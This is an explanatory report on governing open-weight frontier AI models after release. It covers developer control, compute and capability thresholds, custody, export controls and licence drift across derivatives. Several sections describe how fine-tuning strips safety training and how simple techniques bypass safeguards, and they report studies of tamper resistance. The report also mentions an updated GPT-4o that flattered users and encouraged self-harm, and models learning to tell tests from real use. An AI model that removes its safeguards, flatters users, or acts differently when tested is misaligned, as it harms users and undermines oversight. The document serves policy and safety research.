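# Governing open-weight frontier AI models after release: custody of copies, controlled repositories, export controls and registration

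## What happens when model weights are released

An open-weight AI model has weights that anyone may download. Weights are numbers set during training. Together with the model's architecture, which specifies the calculations that use them, they make up a working model. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, alter it and share it, and the developer can no longer monitor, update or recall that copy. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed several ways to govern such models after release: rules on who is responsible for copies, repositories that supply weights only to approved users, export controls, registration, and duties on those who run the models.

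The debate intensified in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the best American ones. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies then signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026).

### Inside a download

Developers usually state a model's size as its number of parameters, a term that for most purposes means weights. A model with "7 billion parameters" has 7 billion such numbers, which together encode what the model has learned about language and the world, as the University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows* page explains. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card.

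A released model is a folder of files. On Hugging Face, a repository (a service that stores weights for download), Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes in 118 files. Ninety-six of them hold the weights, most at about 17 gigabytes each. The others include configuration files, short programs that prepare text and images for the model, a licence and a README. The total is a little over half a byte per parameter because Moonshot stores the weights in a compact four-bit format. A consumer hard disk can hold all of it, but running the model takes a good deal of specialised hardware.

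Weights can't be used on their own, so *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) requires an open-weight model to include the complete weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units a model processes), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) details how users also depend on file formats their software can load, scripts that convert between formats, and a program to run the model. Most people get these through Hugging Face and a few widely shared programs. A user who needs nothing more from the developer may therefore still need something from a repository, which makes repositories a possible point of regulation.

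### Open-weight, open-source and hosted

People often call these models "open source", usually incorrectly. Developers who publish weights rarely publish the training data and training code too, and some attach licence terms that are unusual for open-source software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives Meta's Llama models as an example.

Outsiders can run and modify Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, but they cannot rebuild it or check what it learned from. Nvidia, which offers the model on its own service, lists the size of the training data and the methods used to collect and label it as "undisclosed". Moonshot's licence permits copying, modification, fine-tuning (further training on new examples) and resale. But a company that sells access to language models, and whose group revenue passes $20 million in any twelve months, must sign a separate agreement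 with Moonshot before any commercial use.

For governance after release, the missing training data makes little difference. The weights are enough to run a model and to alter it.

The other main way to use a model is hosted access, in which the user sends requests to someone else's servers and never receives the weights. Some users get only a chat application. Others get an API, which lets their own software send requests, and some providers let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the provider's machines. A "closed" model is one that outsiders can reach only in these ways, or not at all.

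An open-weight model can also be hosted, meaning that a company runs it on its servers and gives others access to it. Anyone may download Kimi K3, but a customer who lacks the hardware to run it can rent it from Moonshot, Nvidia or another host.

### Which powers end with the download

Kapoor and colleagues (2024) listed five properties that distinguish open-weight models, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats the list. Users get broader access, can customise the model more freely, and can adapt and run it locally. Developers can no longer withdraw access or monitor use.

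Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe in more detail the control a developer loses over downloaded copies. A developer that hosts its model can monitor and limit usage, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, improve the safeguards (the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests) or shut the model down.

| Power | Over a model the developer hosts | Over a downloaded copy |
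|---|---|---|
| Monitor | It can read requests and answers and look for patterns of abuse | None: the copy may run on a machine with no internet connection |
| Limit | It can cap volume, filter content and check who its customers are | None: whoever runs the copy can switch off any filters that came with it |
| Update | One change reaches every user | It can publish a new version, which nobody has to install |
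| Suspend | It can close a single account | None: there is no account to close |
| Withdraw | It can stop running the model | It can stop offering the files, but existing copies go on working |

Two OpenAI releases from 2025 illustrate the last rows. In April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. In August it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which at one point was downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not have reversed this release if a similar fault had turned up.

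A developer keeps a little control beyond the technical control described in the table. It can sue a company for using the model in a way the licence forbids, if it can find the company. It can also ask a repository to remove the files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges removal to be a real obstacle to casual users, though a determined person can still get a copy from someone who saved one.

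A developer loses these powers only over the copies that others run. Moonshot keeps all five over the Kimi K3 service that it runs itself. Nvidia has them over its own customers, because Nvidia's servers handle the requests. Release therefore gives the powers to whoever runs each copy, and their use depends on that operator. A large cloud company may monitor its customers closely, but when people run a model for themselves at home, nobody else can monitor what they do with it.

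A developer has complete control only over when it releases a model's weights, and it cannot reverse the release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the research group Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes how Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages for this reason. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

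### Who holds what

The developer trains the model. It decides whether to release the weights, when, under what licence and with which safeguards built in.

A repository, such as Hugging Face or its Chinese counterpart ModelScope, controls which models it lists and who may download them. It can also take a model down from its own site.

A modifier makes a derivative, which is a new model built from an existing model's weights by training it further, merging it with other models or compressing it. Modifiers decide what the derivative can do and whether it keeps any of the original safeguards, and they can upload it for others to modify again.

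Whoever hosts a model controls their customers' access to it through identity checks, filters, logs and prices. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) explains that open licences frequently let outside firms run a model commercially, often for no fee, on infrastructure of their choice, and build it into other services.

An operator is anyone who runs a copy of a model. Hosts are one kind of operator. Others, such as hospitals, ministries, criminal groups and hobbyists, run a copy for their own purposes. These operators control everything about their copy, including whether anyone else learns of it. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on ordinary computers, without the monitoring that a cloud service makes possible.

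The end user of a hosted model controls little beyond the requests and what happens to the answers, but an end user who downloads the weights is also an operator. Roles overlap like this throughout the chain, so a law that puts a duty on "the developer" or "the provider" has to specify which role the term covers.

### The case for release

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July industry letter, makes a mainly economic case for open weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If the weights are open, a start-up or a university can build on the model without paying that cost or a frontier developer's prices for every small task. The signatories expect this to increase competition among model developers, chip makers, cloud companies and application firms.

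They also stress control for customers. An organisation that runs its own copy keeps its data on its own premises and cannot be locked in to one supplier. The US government, for example, can run OpenAI's gpt-oss models on classified networks cut off from the internet, with "no OpenAI relationship and no usage policy to negotiate", in the words of *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). This benefits the buyer, but it also removes the developer's usage policy, which some people saw as a useful check on what governments do with AI.

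The argument about dependence is stronger for poorer countries. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that most countries cannot train a frontier model, so they must realistically choose between adapting someone else's weights and sending their data to a foreign company. Adapted models can also help people whom a large developer might never serve, such as speakers of minority languages. The Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* makes a more political version of the argument, presenting open weights as the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism.

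Released weights also let scientists study a model directly. A closed chat service may rewrite a question before the model receives it, pass it through more than one model and edit the answer, so a researcher cannot be sure what produced the final text. With the weights, the researcher can see the probability that the model assigns to every possible next word. Some research on how models work internally is impossible without access to the weights. Casper and colleagues credit the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with making independent safety research possible on a system near the frontier. The letter's signatories say openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security", since more people can look for faults and fix them.

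### The case for caution

The most concrete worry is that people can remove a model's safeguards. Filters are separate programs that an operator can leave out. Removing refusals trained into the weights takes slightly more work. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, using less than $200 of computing. People also do this outside laboratories. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards by accident.

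Gomes objects that closed models have the same weakness. Qi and colleagues broke the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. The objection is fair against anyone who treats closed models as safe by default. Toh and Jain answer that a provider can detect such an attack on its own service and revoke access to the fine-tuned model, whereas nobody can do that with a downloaded copy.

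The second worry is misuse that nobody sees. Tse and colleagues, one of whose two organisations releases open-weight models, write that developers cannot watch deployments, spot patterns of abuse or trace a particular harm to its source. However, they add that the largest models need so much hardware that few people can run or retrain them, which concentrates the danger at the frontier among well-resourced groups. This is only partly reassuring, because one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

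Developers cannot recall released weights. A developer that finds a dangerous ability or an ordinary defect after release can warn people and publish a corrected version, but it cannot make them switch, and products built on the old weights will have the same fault.

Few people dispute these facts. The signatories of the July letter acknowledge that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whose models are closed, agrees with much of the letter in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He opposes a ban and describes open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. The two sides disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories think that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Amodei doubts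 that this argument holds in biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while vaccines and treatments take years. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to find out. Neither document contains a measurement that would settle the matter. The answer may well differ between fields, because a defender can use the same model as the attacker to find and patch a software flaw in days, but no one can protect a population from a new virus that fast.

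People also disagree about what to compare a release with. Many researchers favour assessing marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. By that test, a release that only matches what is already available adds little risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of small increases can still add up to a large one. The question of comparison also applies to restrictions. Gomes expects that people who lose access to open weights will often turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools or foreign suppliers, where oversight is even weaker.

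### Four questions for regulators

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear who is responsible for a copy that its developer can no longer control and that someone has modified to do harm. Moonshot disclaims all liability in its licence for Kimi K3.

Developers have tried staged and gated releases to control access to weights without closing the model altogether. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of practice in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly.

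A government can license the shipment of a machine across a border. Released model weights are different because anyone in the world can download them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at certain chokepoints.

If governments want a record of the open-weight models in use, should they register each model, each deployment of it, or the operator who runs it?

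## Which models a rule would cover

*Beyond the Binary* reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025, and that some of the ten most downloaded were about 400 times larger than others. A rule covering all of them would burden many harmless projects, so every mechanism needs a test for which models it covers. Lawmakers and developers have mainly looked at the computing power used to train a model, its measured abilities in dangerous fields, and the risk its release adds beyond what is already available.

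### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and it imposes extra duties on the providers of such models. A US export rule, since withdrawn, set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. By this estimate, training a research model with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, less than 1/400 of the EU figure.

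This test is attractive because a developer can calculate the compute before training starts, and nobody has to argue about what counts as dangerous. But compute is only an input, and developers keep getting more capable models from the same amount. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. A fixed threshold therefore misses a growing number of capable models. It can also cover a large model that is of no use to an attacker. The EU law partly allows for these problems, since the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

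Training compute is also hard for outsiders to check. For example, nobody outside Moonshot can calculate the figure for Kimi K3 without the size of its training data. Retraining a published model for a harmful purpose may also add very little compute to the total.

### Dangerous capability, with the safeguards off

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do. OpenAI, for example, rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. The developer of a hosted model can take its safeguards into account when deciding whether a release is acceptable. But people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so its developer has to test the model as if it had none.

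Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested how dangerous an attacker could make it, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one further. Acting as that attacker, they made a version that almost never refused requests, with no loss of general ability, and others that were as capable in biology or cybersecurity as they could make them.

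One of the biology tests asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released version would not have shown how much the model knew.

Even so, the modified model stayed below OpenAI's High level. It scored one point more than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, but did worse than o3 on the company's other biology tests. The team also trained it on 264 hacking-competition challenges, but this hardly improved its cybersecurity skills, and it remained behind o3. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. The team estimated that the modified model would need 367 tries at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. OpenAI's internal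 safety advisers reviewed the work and agreed that the model had not reached High, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

OpenAI was testing its own product, though with a tougher method than most developers use. A better-equipped attacker might get further. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that they did not try putting back the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. Open-weight models have also become much more capable since August 2025, so the reassuring result is weak evidence about current ones.

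If refusals can be removed this easily, a developer might try to keep the dangerous knowledge out from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on a full collection of text and others on the same collection with much of the sensitive biology removed. They used a word list to flag documents. The strictest filter dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the final phase. A milder filter used a small classifier to recheck documents flagged in the final phase. Filtering with the classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

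On the harder version of a biology test the filtered models scored no better than chance, and they did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. The team then tried to teach them the missing material, with up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text. The models held out far better than models with defences added after training, which other researchers had usually undone within several hundred steps. (All the models had the same design and the same amount of training text, so a compute threshold would treat them identically.)

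Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplied along with the question. No defence in the study withstood further training combined with supplied information. The attacks took only about 17 hours on two processors, so they are little guide to what the well-funded attacker OpenAI had in mind could do. OpenAI had less encouraging results when it cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such cut. This doesn't strictly conflict with the study's results, because halving the material is a much weaker measure than removing it.

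*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) disputes the main finding. The same model can be written as different sets of numbers that give the same answers but respond differently to further training. The paper reports that an unfiltered model can be rewritten in this way, with little effort, to show the same apparent resistance as a filtered one. If that is right, a filtered model may still lack some knowledge at release, but filtering does little to stop an attacker from adding it through further training.

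The dispute fits a pattern in which defences fail sooner in other people's tests than in their designers' own. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of standard tests covering nine kinds of tampering and 21 open-weight models, notes that designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. The best defences last several hundred steps when others test them. Tse and colleagues nevertheless rank data filtering among the most durable defences available. That may be true, but the evidence is too weak for a regulator to exempt a model because its developer filtered the training data.

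Capability tests also have faults. Most use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and some stand-ins are poor. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on a widely used four-choice biology test, where guessing would score 25%. They had to remove the questions that models could answer with such tricks. Models are also getting better at telling a test from real use, as Tse and colleagues note, which makes a low score harder to trust. Unlike compute, capability is known only after the model exists and someone has paid to test it.

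### Added risk

A threshold can also depend on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of models already available. To estimate this for gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues compared it with DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models from Chinese companies. On most of the biology tests, at least one of the three already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the modified gpt-oss beat R1-0528 by about three to five points. OpenAI concluded that the release would add only a little risk.

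The comparison was uneven because the team modified only its own model. If it had modified the others too, they would probably have scored higher and gpt-oss would have added even less.

A bigger problem is that small increases in risk add up, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to weigh absolute risk as well.

Tse and colleagues compare open-weight releases with the best closed models. They recommend the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring for an open-weight model that exceeds them, standard tests for one that equals them, and lighter measures for one well below. This saves effort, but it works only while the best closed models are not very dangerous. Once those models can do serious damage, an open-weight model some way behind them may be able to as well.

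### Zones, tiers and proportional testing

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 sorts models into three zones. A model is green if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, including the risk from versions that other people have stripped of safeguards or retrained. Its developer can publish the weights. A model is yellow if the risk is tolerable only with restrictions, such as staged release, access for vetted researchers, or hosting the model while the developer decides whether to release the weights. If a model is red, the developer suspends release. If a model turns out to be red after its weights are public, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem.

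The framework places a model by weighing four dimensions:

- Deployment environment: where people run the model, for what purpose and under what oversight.
- Threat source: the people, errors or faults that could cause harm.
- Enabling capability: for an open-weight model, what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights after retraining them.
- Societal resilience: how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

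A release crosses the threshold when the environment, threats and capability together exceed what society can absorb.

Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight models need lower capability thresholds than closed ones. A company that hosts a model can tolerate more capability because monitoring, usage limits and bans reduce some of the risk. Published weights, by contrast, are available to everyone at once, from casual users to teams with as much money and skill as a developer. Tse and colleagues accept that the threshold for open-weight models could rise over time if the open-weight community proves good at finding and fixing threats.

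The argument is hard to fault, given how poorly safeguards last, but it is less clear how to turn it into a rule. The framework calls for a "holistic judgment" without specifying how much lower the threshold should be. Including resilience is also awkward. Under the framework, the same model could be safe to release into one society and not another, but weights published in one country are available in every country. A rule that accounted for resilience would therefore have to set its threshold by the least prepared country.

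Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Under the framework, an evaluator should assume that safeguards will be removed or bypassed, so the 64% to 100% figure hardly matters. The main question is whether a model that can build complete cyberattacks by itself belonged in the green zone. Fasano and colleagues think it gives malicious users a significant boost, but that defenders can use it too.

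*Beyond the Binary* puts the burden of proof on the developer, and a model becomes more open as evidence of its safety accumulates. Most models would stay fully open. If a frontier model passed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, credentialed researchers could download it, and others could work with it in a sandbox, a closed environment from which they couldn't download the weights. In practice, these middle tiers look much like the yellow zone. Some future models might not qualify for any open tier. The proposal leaves the thresholds to government AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biology, and it treats a model's size as only a rough guide to its risk.

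Both schemes need test results that developers seldom produce. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) call for evaluations designed around the risks of open weights, since most current practice was built for closed models. They propose how to test a model but don't specify which results should block a release. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against four criteria. One family met all four, and most met none. A capability threshold adopted today would therefore have to come with a duty to test.

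### How much time a control buys

If a dangerous ability appears first in closed models, the lag before an open-weight model matches it gives people time to prepare. Several groups estimated this lag in 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks against computer networks. The best open-weight model in its July paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, was Z.AI's GLM-5.2. On the short tasks, it matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the network attacks, it matched those released just under seven months earlier. The lag for most of 2025 had been six to ten months. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on only a few simulations, which had no active defenders.

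Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber capability. Epoch AI had found a smaller gap in general ability in May, when the best open-weight models were on average four months behind on its overall index.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, also looked at general ability, using a composite benchmark score built for comparisons over time. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

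So the lag is somewhere between two and seven months, depending on the field, the date and the method. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that draws on 17 benchmarks, puts it at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. This may be because developers can train, deliberately or not, on public questions. All these figures count from the day a closed model became available to customers, but Raschka notes that companies may have had equally good models for longer.

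A few months of restricted access can give defenders time to find vulnerabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, its first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish. Trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had similar abilities.

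Five months is useful for software if fixes reach users, but it would help much less in biology. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each when the fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

The delay from a rule that holds back open weights depends on the gap between the open-weight models it covers and the best one it does not cover. By Raschka's figures, the leading Chinese open-weight model is about three months ahead of the leading American one. A US rule that applied only to American developers would not currently delay access to greater general ability, because a better model is already available from China.

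A regulator who tracks only the gap between open-weight and closed models can also miss a growing danger, because open-weight models can become more capable while the gap stays the same. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports in December that the gap in cyber capability had broadly held since July. But Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security. No open-weight model had reached that level before.

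### The US review of August 2026

The US government's pre-release review of August 2026 left out open-weight models. One possible defence is that open-weight models trail the best closed models by some months, so reviewers who test the closed models see roughly what open-weight models will later be able to do. Dario Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing would cover both open-weight and closed models.

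The main reason to include open-weight models is that the period before publication is the last chance to act on a bad test result. CAISI's September assessment of GLM-5.3 shows that the government can test such models.

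## How copies spread and which duties follow them

Custody means possessing a copy of the weights and having a duty to account for it. Most people who download an open-weight model have no such duty. They don't have to tell anyone where they keep the copy, who else can use it or whether they have passed it on.

### Custody of dangerous pathogens

The United States has a strict custody system for dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The system is called the Federal Select Agent Program, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run it jointly. With some exceptions, a laboratory must register before it can hold a listed agent, and anyone who will handle one must first pass an FBI background check. Holding an agent without the required registration is a crime. The laboratory must keep an inventory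 of its long-term stocks that records where each one is and who has taken material out, and inspectors can visit without notice. It needs the program's approval before it sends a sample elsewhere, and the recipient must report when the sample arrives or if it is overdue.

Pathogens are a closer comparison to model weights than uranium is, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from one vial. But pathogens are harder to copy and send than weights, since growing them takes equipment and skill, and they have to be physically shipped. Even so, laboratories can lose track of them. In 2014, staff found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health.

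Most of the system's assumptions fail for files. Approving a transfer requires an identifiable sender and recipient, and inspectors need an address to visit. But Hugging Face's record for *GLM-5.3*, the Z.AI model released in August 2026, shows no access control, so people can download it without giving a name or address. An inventory is practical when copies are few and take effort to make, but a company that runs a model on twenty groups of servers routinely makes twenty copies, and its backup system may make more. A laboratory may notice that a vial is missing, but someone who steals a file leaves the original in place.

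The comparison between files and vials works better for registration. A government could order the holders of a file to register, just as it orders the holders of a vial, but it would have difficulty finding the people who ignored the order.

Gomes compares weights to encryption software, which governments struggled to contain, and contrasts both with centrifuges. He concludes that governments should regulate hardware rather than weights. The comparison to encryption software fits a small model that runs on a laptop better than it fits Kimi K3, because inspectors could in principle find the hardware that the full Kimi K3 model runs on.

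### From developer to app

Z.AI put the weights of GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face, where other people soon posted compressed versions. A user called Coder40-95 posted one as *GLM-5.3-GGUF*, named after a file format that makes models easier to run on ordinary computers. The page repeats instructions and file names from Unsloth, a company that makes compressed models, so the files may well have come from Unsloth. But the page lists only Z.AI's original as the parent. If Unsloth did make the files, the page's record of where the model came from leaves out one holder.

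The rest of this example is hypothetical. A hobbyist converts the compressed files back into an editable format, merges them with someone else's fine-tuned GLM-5.3 by averaging the two sets of weights, and uploads the result. A small company hosts the merged model, and an app developer builds a chatbot that sends its requests to that host.

| Party | Does it hold a copy? | Who knows? | What binds it? |
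|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (Z.AI) | Yes | Everyone | The law where it operates; it wrote the licence for others |
| Repository (Hugging Face) | Yes | Everyone, since the listing is public | The licence, its own content policy and takedown law |
| Compressor | Yes | Anyone who finds the page; nobody has to tell Z.AI | The licence and the repository's terms |
| Merger | Yes | The public, if the hobbyist uploads the model and names both parents | The licences of both parents, which the hobbyist may not have read |
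| Host | Yes | Its customers, who may see only the merged model's name | The same licences, plus its contracts with customers |
| App developer | No | The host, which has a paying account | The host's terms of service |

The people who use the chatbot may not know that GLM-5.3 is involved. Z.AI can search Hugging Face for derivatives that name its model, but it can't see the ones that companies keep on their own servers. A duty on everyone who holds a copy would not cover the app developer, who decides what the chatbot is for.

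Information about the licence terms can disappear even without a merge. Featherless' *GLM-5.3* (2026), a host's page selling access to Z.AI's original model, lists the licence only as "other". A customer has to go back to Hugging Face to find out what that means.

### What licences require

Licence terms are the only duties that developers intend to follow each copy of a model, and many licences require little. The MIT licence allows almost any use, including resale, provided that the copyright notice and licence text stay with the copy. Apache 2.0 is similar but adds a patent licence and requires people to mark the files they change. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that permissive licences, mostly these two, made up over 60% of reported licences. A developer who chooses a permissive licence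 has no contractual grounds to object to misuse, even if it has good records of who holds the model.

Other licences restrict use. The OpenRAIL family, for example, bans listed harmful purposes and requires anyone who passes on a model or a derivative to impose the same bans. Google's earlier terms for its Gemma models were similar. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models whose licences include an acceptable-use policy made up a growing share of downloads.

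That trend has since split. Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* that Google and Meta have switched to Apache 2.0, while the leading Chinese developers have become more restrictive. MiniMax's M3, for instance, comes with a list of prohibited uses, and companies above a revenue threshold need a separate agreement.

Z.AI released GLM-5.2 and earlier models under the MIT licence. For GLM-5.3 it kept the MIT text almost word for word and added one condition, according to *GLM-5.3*, a reading of the licence file by the Italian technology company noze. The condition applies to companies that sell "Model as a Service", which means letting others run or fine-tune the model with real control over the inputs, parameters or training data. If such a company and its affiliates together take in more than $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months, the company "must pass Z.AI's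 security review before using the Software or its derivative works" commercially, as quoted by Brand and Lambert. Z.AI decides what the review covers and how to conduct it, but must do so reasonably.

The clause exempts products that build the model into specific features, and services that only relay requests to someone else's host. The app developer in the example would therefore be exempt at any size, and the small host because of its revenue. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has a plain MIT licence.

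This is oddly targeted as a safety measure because it covers a few very large cloud companies, which probably have the best security teams of any potential host, and leaves out small hosts that don't check their customers. It could still help if large hosts serve most users and the review makes them monitor for abuse. Brand and Lambert also point out that the English text never defines "affiliates", although Chinese law defines the corresponding Chinese term.

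Because the clause refers to derivative works, a large host can't avoid the review just by using a compressed version. It is less clear what happens when a modifier uses the licence's right to sublicense and passes the model on without the clause. Z.AI would presumably argue that a modifier can't give away more rights than it received.

### How far restrictions survive

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how long use restrictions stay visible as people build models from other models. In October 2025 they collected the records of 2,142,823 public repositories on Hugging Face and identified 1,033,781 links between a parent model and a derivative. They took the parent from a model's metadata if it was listed there, and otherwise tried to infer it from the README and the repository's name.

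A program then searched the licences for restrictions on harmful use. It looked for prohibitions such as "must not" near words for harms such as surveillance or malware, and for the names of well-known responsible-use licences. In a test on 200 licences, it found 91% of those with restrictions, and 96% of its flags were correct. The team selected the 1,916 models that had a restriction and no recorded parent, and followed their 133,812 descendants for up to ten steps.

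The share of descendants with a visible restriction halved every 1.31 steps. At that rate, about 59% would still have one after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. The share fell substantially in each of the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

Xu and colleagues also measured how often an outsider could tell from public records whether restrictions applied. They counted a model as undecidable in any of these cases:

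- It had no usable licence information of its own.
- One of its ancestors had none.
- It merged parents with conflicting terms, and too little evidence existed to reconcile them.

Only 38% of models passed this test one step from the source. The share recovered somewhat over the next few steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. The team defines the "governance horizon" as the step at which the share drops to 20% or below, and places it at seven steps.

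The study's result for the first step matters more than the seven-step figure it is named for. *Economies of Open Intelligence* finds that only 7% of downloads go to models two or more steps from the source, so few users ever use a model seven steps away. Most derivatives are close to the source, and even for most of those, an outsider can't determine the terms.

The test is harsh, failing even a model with a clear licence if any ancestor lacks one. Under the study's rules, a licence that is neither permissive nor restrictive on ethical grounds also seems to count as missing. GLM-5.3's licence would probably fall into this group, because its extra clause concerns revenue and a security review. Both rules lower the share of models that pass, but neither affects the half-life, which counts only visible restrictions.

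The data come from one site on one date and leave out repositories with restricted access, where users often have to accept the terms before downloading. The method for finding parents was accurate overall, but it wrongly assigned a parent to about 31% of the test repositories that had none.

Other studies have found the same drift. Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives tend to move from restrictive licences to permissive ones, sometimes in breach of the parent's terms. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) followed models into the software that uses them. The software kept the same kind of terms as the model in 6.7% of cases for non-commercial terms, 0.4% for licences written specifically for machine learning, and 91.9% for permissive terms. Some of these changes are legitimate, since a program that uses a model doesn't always need to carry the model's licence, but they make the program's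 licence a poor guide to what its user may do.

Merging makes the problem slightly worse. When only some of the parent models had use restrictions, 6.6% of merged models had a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% when all the parents had restrictions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the age of the repositories might explain part of the difference.

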